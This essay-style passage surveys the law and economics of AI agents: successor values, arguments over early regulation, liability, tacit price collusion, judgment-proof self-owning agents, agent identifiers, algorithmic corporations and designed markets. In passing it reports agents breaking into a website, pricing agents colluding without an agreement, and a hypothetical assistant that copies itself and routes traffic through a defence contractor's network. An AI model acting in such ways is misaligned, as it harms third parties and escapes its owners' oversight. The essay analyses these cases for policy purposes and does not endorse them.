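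Cooperation based only on self-interest is also fragile. A friend may stay loyal even when loyalty is against their interests, but an agent that keeps reassessing the benefits of every deal would leave as soon as leaving became the better option. People evolved feelings that keep them loyal in such cases, partly because nobody can work out the best choice every time. More capable agents may have less need for such feelings.

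However, future agents could begin with something close to human values, because today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Competition might take a long time to remove those values if they slowed growth only slightly. In the example, a population whose concern for people slowed its growth by 0.1 percentage points still held a 39% share after 500 periods.

### Whether it would be bad for others to take over

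Two people could agree that machines will come to run the economy and still disagree about whether that would be bad, because what would survive competition is a factual question, separate from the moral question of what should survive.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks descendants very different from people today may be acceptable. Values have always changed between generations, and someone from the year 1000 would probably find much of modern life shocking. Hanson regards AIs as descendants too, because people make them and train them on human culture. If people don't insist that their distant biological descendants share their values, he sees little reason to insist that artificial ones do.

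In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy of computer copies of human minds that run too fast for ordinary people to compete. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, competition fills this economy mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Even successors that began as human minds might therefore live in ways that few people today would choose.

He does care how values change, though, and worries that human culture is already drifting in harmful directions because too little now weeds out customs that make people worse off. Kulveit and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry about AI, since they fear strong selection for things that don't benefit people.

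Hanson is right that it would be arrogant to fix today's values in place forever. If people had done so in 1700, slavery might still be legal. But slavery ended partly because people argued and fought against it, and many slaveholders' descendants came to agree that it was wrong. If agents replace human values by outbidding everyone who holds them, they don't have to persuade anyone. The values that spread through competition may or may not be better than the ones they replace.

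The comparison with grandchildren also assumes that the successors have lives they can enjoy. If agents feel nothing, they could run a rich and inventive civilisation that benefits nobody, which Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children". Someone willing to leave the future to conscious machines might object to leaving it to machines that feel nothing.

People alive today also have claims of their own. A woman may accept that her great-grandchildren will live by values she dislikes and still not agree to let them take her house while she lives in it. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that losing control would be an enormous loss even if everyone stayed comfortable, because humanity could no longer use its resources for purposes it had chosen. Hanson could reply that no generation has ever controlled the distant future, just as the people of 1700 did not choose the world of 2000.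 But unlike the people of 1700, many people alive today may have to live in the future he describes, a world that agents run.

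## Whether general law and competition are enough

Requiring human oversight of critical decisions or limiting what AI may own, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would mean writing agent-specific rules. Supporters of minimal regulation expect most such rules to do more harm than good, for three reasons:

1. Regulators don't know enough to write good rules before they see how people use agents.
2. Rules tend to protect the companies that already lead the market.
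3. Existing law and competition already punish harm, so extra rules would add more cost than protection.

### The case against early rules

In July 2026, economists argued over a short public statement on AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues organised it and sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The full text, in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

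John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution replied that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. The National reports that Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, joked that the people who really need guardrails are those who build them for new technologies. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, answered that AI companies are in effect trying to replace people, so somebody has to redirect them. The statement covers all AI and proposes no particular rule, so the dispute is mostly about which side has the burden of proof.

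Cochrane argued on a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute that anyone who proposes a rule should identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself could fail. Until then, he thinks, people can deal with problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft safety.

The history of steam supports only part of this argument. Boilers on American steamboats kept exploding, so Congress passed a safety law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852. Lawmakers waited for evidence of harm, as Cochrane recommends, but many passengers died before they acted, and ordinary lawsuits had not prevented the explosions.

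The harm from waiting depends on how fast a problem grows. If lawmakers take three years to respond to a type of fraud by agents, the fraud will be twice as large by then if it doubles every three years, and 64 times as large if it doubles every six months. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* proposes a compromise in which governments build the capacity to respond quickly instead of steering AI in advance. But officials can respond quickly only if they hear about incidents and can find out what happened, which may require some rules on reporting and records beforehand.

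Cochrane also explains why AI companies might welcome regulation. A developer may spend $100 billion on a model that loses half its value in about six months, so it has good reason to want rules that keep competitors out. Even a well-meant rule can do this. If every provider of agents had to spend $2 million a year on audits, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on them, while a company with $2 million would spend all of it.

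Lawmakers can exempt small companies, though a small company's agent can do as much damage as a large company's. A lack of rules can also protect incumbents, for instance by leaving a platform free to block its customers' own agents. Cochrane also worries that officials who approve models before release would censor them. This is a good objection to licensing chatbots, but a much weaker one to requiring agents to keep records of their payments.

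Competition can make a technology safer without any rules. The National cites spam filters and seat belts, which companies developed to attract customers. But a spam filter protects the person who chose the email service, whereas a pedestrian has no say in which car hits her. Seat belts also did little for people who didn't wear them, and only about one in seven Americans wore them in the early 1980s, before states began to require it.

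### What software and a limited state can do

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) argues that existing technical and legal controls, together with better training of models, can handle most of the harms people fear from agents. Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees and estate agents. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, including how to limit an AI agent's authority and what the agent owes to the people it deals with. They don't want courts to apply it directly to software.

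Desai and Riedl discuss the fear that an agent might order a thousand pizzas by mistake. Agents often place orders through a software interface that the seller controls, so a pizza company can limit the size of an order or ask for confirmation. They point out that online shops already deal with bots and distant customers while selling more than $1 trillion of goods a year in the United States. Such controls work less well if an agent clicks through a website as a person would, and not at all if it breaks in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

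Desai and Riedl find that engineers have paid too little attention to conflicts of interest. They want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, which forbids human agents from favouring a seller in return for a secret commission. This would be "soft law", a standard that no government directly enforces, so a company that earns $40 whenever its agent books the more expensive flight would have little reason to adopt it.

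Krier wants the state to stop planning and concentrate on what only it can do, which is to define property, enforce contracts and punish crime. Within those limits, companies would set terms for their agents and compete for users. He also wants the state to ban acts too dangerous to price, such as making a germ that could cause a pandemic. Enforcing that ban could require the kind of laboratory monitoring Bostrom describes, so even Krier's smaller state could be very intrusive.

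He also accepts that existing law has gaps. It may be unclear how developers, providers and users should share responsibility, or how to prove criminal intent when software carried out the act. How much these gaps matter depends on the kind of harm.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

General law works best when an agent makes a bad deal. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a customer he could have a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. Similarly, a shop whose agent sells a product at half price will usually have to honour the sale, unless the buyer must have known it was a mistake.

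Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that lawyers mostly agree software can't be an agent in the legal sense. Courts can instead treat it as a tool of the person or company it acts for. This often helps the other party to a deal. An employer can sometimes escape a deal by showing that an employee had no authority to make it, but a company can't easily make that argument about its own software.

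Victims have more trouble when there is no contract. Many crimes require intent. The main American hacking law, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Someone whose agent breaks into a website while researching medical spending has no such intention.

The victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to show that the owner was careless. If the agent had passed every reasonable test and then made a one-in-a-million error, the victim might get nothing. An employer, by contrast, has to pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work even if it chose and trained the employee well. Lawmakers could extend that rule to agents, though owners would then pay for some accidents they could not have prevented.

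### Pricing agents that collude without an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the EU prohibits agreements to fix prices, including those that companies carry out with software. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing with competitors to fix prices and using pricing software to do it. But Fish and colleagues found that agents can also keep prices high without communicating. If two real companies used such agents, prosecutors would have no agreement to prove.

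Courts can't solve the problem just by banning high prices, because they would have to work out what the competitive price is. In the simulated market, the researchers knew it was $1.47 because they had programmed the customers. A court would see only that both companies charged $1.92, which might reflect high costs or strong demand.

States have started to regulate some pricing software. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. New York has a similar law on software that coordinates rents. Neither law clearly covers companies that independently choose different agents and never conspire.

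Regulators could instead require companies to test pricing agents in simulated markets before using them. This rule would apply specifically to agents, and the tests might miss behaviour that appears only when an agent interacts with a competitor's agent. Competition from new sellers would be a better remedy in some markets, but it would help little in a town with two petrol stations and no room for a third.

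### Harm from thousands of agents with different owners

Suppose 5,000 patients' agents check a clinic's booking system so often that it crashes, costing the clinic $50,000. Each owner's share is $10, much less than it would cost to sue that owner. The clinic would also struggle to prove that any one owner caused the crash. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions, and 4,999 agents would have crashed the system too.

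Courts have sometimes found ways around such problems. In 1980 California's Supreme Court considered a lawsuit by women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not show which company had made the pills, so the court let them claim damages from several manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A court might similarly divide the clinic's loss among the developers of the agents. But those manufacturers had all sold the same harmful drug, while each patient's agent may have behaved reasonably on its own.

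A simpler remedy is for the clinic to limit how often an agent can connect. People can often protect themselves this way when they control access to what the agents use. Residents can't do the same if thousands of delivery agents choose their street as a shortcut.

Sometimes nobody can tell which agents were involved. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI reports that the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. A court could not decide who had been careless without finding out which agent did what, and for whom.

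### A self-owning agent with no money

Suppose a self-owning agent has $1,000 and takes a job with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. It could remove the risk with a $500 safety check. The check is worthwhile, since it prevents an average loss of $10,000. But the agent can lose at most $1,000, so the check saves it only $10 on average, and it has no financial reason to pay for it.

This "judgment-proof problem", which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986, also arises with people and small companies. The law can send a reckless person to prison or ban her from running a business, but deleting an agent might have little effect if a copy could carry on with the same goals.

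Compulsory insurance would help. An insurer would charge at least $10,000 to cover the job without the safety check and much less with it, so the agent would save money by paying for the check. But insurers would at first have little data on how often such agents fail. The law could instead make whoever created the agent pay for the damage it causes. Creators would then want to keep control over their agents, which would undermine self-ownership.

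The law doesn't yet recognise self-owning agents, but someone might be able to create something close to one. As Arbel and colleagues note, Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control an ordinary legal entity through the entity's private rules. Lynn LoPucki expected companies run by algorithms to be useful mainly for crime and wanted to ban them.

### Which laws cover agents

By October 2026, the US Congress had not passed a general law on AI. Several older or narrower laws still apply to agents in the United States, and the EU has broader ones.

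| Law | Applies since | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US E-SIGN Act | 2000 | Stops courts from rejecting a contract just because software made it | Agents whose acts the law can't attribute to a person |
| California's bot law | 2019 | Bans bots from deceiving people about being bots to sell something or sway a vote | Agents that deceive other agents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Makes leading developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | Everyday harms |
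| California's AB 316 | January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Victims who can't prove the rest of their case |
| EU AI Act | February 2025, in stages | Bans some uses and regulates developers of general-purpose models | Any separate rules for agents |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective software, even if they were careful | Purely financial losses |

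American contract law provided for electronic agents unusually early. A model law from 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two electronic agents to make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. It also lets someone cancel a deal if she made a mistake, such as typing the wrong number, while dealing with a seller's software and had no chance to correct it. This protection does not cover someone whose own agent misunderstood her.

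AB 316 rules out an owner's or developer's simplest excuse, that the AI acted on its own, which is similar to what Air Canada argued. SB 53 is closer to the agent-specific rules that supporters of minimal regulation oppose. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which reduces the burden on new companies. Texas's AI law has been in force since January 2026, but its main bans require intent, so they would rarely apply to an agent that went beyond its instructions.

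The EU AI Act covers agents because it defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, do not yet apply.

The Product Liability Directive may matter more to individual victims. If a defective agent overheats someone's boiler and damages her house, she can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. She can't use it to recover $250 that her agent wasted on a flight. The directive also excludes free open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, so there may be no manufacturer to sue over an agent that runs on such software.

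None of the laws in the table requires every agent to carry an identifier or its owner to register it. The laws help most when an agent exceeds its instructions, and much less when nobody can trace the harm.

### Identifying agents and keeping records

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system could have its own identifier, as each aircraft has a registration number. The identifier would link to information such as who operates the system, what safety certificates it has and whether it has been involved in incidents. A clinic could then contact the operator of an agent that was overloading its booking system, or refuse agents without identifiers. In related work, Chan and colleagues suggest that operators also keep logs of what their agents do.

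In the internet connection case from *How to Count AIs*, investigators could look up the agent that approved the connection and ask its operator for the log to see what the agent had been told and which other agents had advised it. Identification would help less with agents that set prices, since their owners are usually already known, and it could not make an agent with no money pay.

Keeping the records would be cheap. If agents did 100 million tasks a day and each log took up a megabyte, a day's logs would fill 100 terabytes. Storing those logs would cost about $2,000 a month at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. The risk to privacy is a bigger problem. Someone who could read all the logs for one identifier might learn about a user's illnesses, debts and job applications, or that she was looking for a lawyer to help her leave a violent husband.

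Operators could reduce this risk by giving an agent a new identifier for each task and revealing the user's name only under a court order. But that would make it harder for a shop to recognise an agent that had cheated it before. Criminals could also steal identifiers, or run an open model without one. If websites responded by accepting only agents from well-known providers, identification would become a barrier to entry for small developers and for people who run their own agents.

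### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues think tracing each agent to a person is not enough, because that person may have been unable to foresee or prevent what the agent did. They compare this to a shop employee who attacks a customer. The law may punish the shop if it was careless, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the attack most easily. They want a way to punish AIs directly too.

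Their proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own but AIs run. It would work as follows:

1. Its owners enter their names and the A-corp's identity in a public registry.
2. A managing AI gets a digital key, and its signature makes an act legally the A-corp's own.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, such as to read network settings or spend up to $100.
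4. Anyone dealing with one of these agents checks its signature and permissions against the registry, typically in a fraction of a second.
5. If an agent causes harm, the victim sues the A-corp and can claim its property.

This would settle many disputes about agents that exceed their instructions. A bank would refuse a $500 payment from an agent allowed to spend only $100. If the manager had given the agent a higher limit by mistake, the A-corp would have to honour the payment.

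The property also gives the AIs something to lose, as in Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights. Punishment has to fall on whatever is pursuing the goal. If two copies share a goal and don't care which of them achieves it, fining one does little if the other keeps the money. In an A-corp, both copies depend on the same property, so both have reason to protect it. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share broad permissions only with agents they trust. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their money and disappear.

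Relying on general law assumes that agents plan ahead well enough to respond to fines. Competition might eventually eliminate badly run A-corps, but each one could harm people before it failed.

Limited liability creates another problem because owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Someone could give a risky A-corp just $1,000 and recreate the problem of the penniless agent. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay if they deliberately underfund a company or use it for fraud. They are also willing to remove the limit if experience shows that it protects owners too much. Requiring every A-corp to hold $1 million would cover the damage in the earlier example, but few households could then afford to run one, whereas an insurance requirement would be a smaller barrier.

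Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would register voluntarily. A pedestrian can't check an A-corp's finances before its vehicle hits her, and a money launderer would want to stay anonymous. They conclude that the law should eventually require registration for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that these agents are registered. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

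Supporters of registering AI agents say people buying things for themselves would face no new checks. That may be hard to achieve, because a shop has to know whether a visitor is a person or an agent before deciding whether to ask for registration. If the shop could be liable for serving an unregistered agent, it might make all its customers prove they are human.

Desai and Riedl worry instead that legal personhood for software could shield people from responsibility. A-corps would reduce this danger by requiring named human owners. Because of that requirement, they would not solve the problem of a self-owning agent unless the law forced the agent to accept an owner.

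### Designed agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues describe the emerging agent economy as accidental and wide open. They would try to prevent harm through market design, with measures such as auctions, reputation systems, audits and partial separation from the human economy.

Auctions could share out scarce resources more fairly. Suppose 100 people want ten doctor's appointments, and each person's agent gets 100 credits a month to bid with. Someone who urgently needs an appointment can spend all her credits on it, and a rich patient can't use money to outbid her. This works only if people can't buy credits or collect several allowances. On Moltbook, owners had an average of about 88 agents each, so an allowance for every agent would have been easy to abuse. The organisers would need to check that each allowance belonged to a different person, which would mean collecting personal data.

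Reputation systems would let agents check how others behaved in past deals. But an agent with a bad record could return under a new name, so others would have to treat all newcomers with suspicion. An honest new business would then lose customers to older ones until it built a record. It could instead put down a deposit that it would lose if it cheated, though this favours businesses with cash to spare.

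Audits can deter cheating even if auditors check only a small share of deals. If cheating earns an agent $100 and auditors check 1% of deals, a penalty of more than $10,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the agent has only $1,000 to lose, auditors have to check more than 10%. Poorly funded agents therefore need to be audited much more often. Audits also give auditors access to private business records and may be expensive for small companies.

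Partial separation could mean that agents trade in their own currency and exchange no more than 1% of it for ordinary money each day. If a faulty agent then created a fortune in false credits, people would have time to notice before most of it reached ordinary banks. But an honest company that needed to pay its staff might have to wait months for its earnings, so it would have a strong reason to trade elsewhere.

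A private marketplace could introduce all these safeguards under minimal regulation, and might attract more customers by doing so if they valued safety. But it would have less reason to protect people who never use it. A government could impose the same limits on all marketplaces, but it would face Cochrane's objection that nobody yet knows what the limits should be. Trials in a few small markets would provide some evidence, though a small market may not fail the same way as one with millions of agents.
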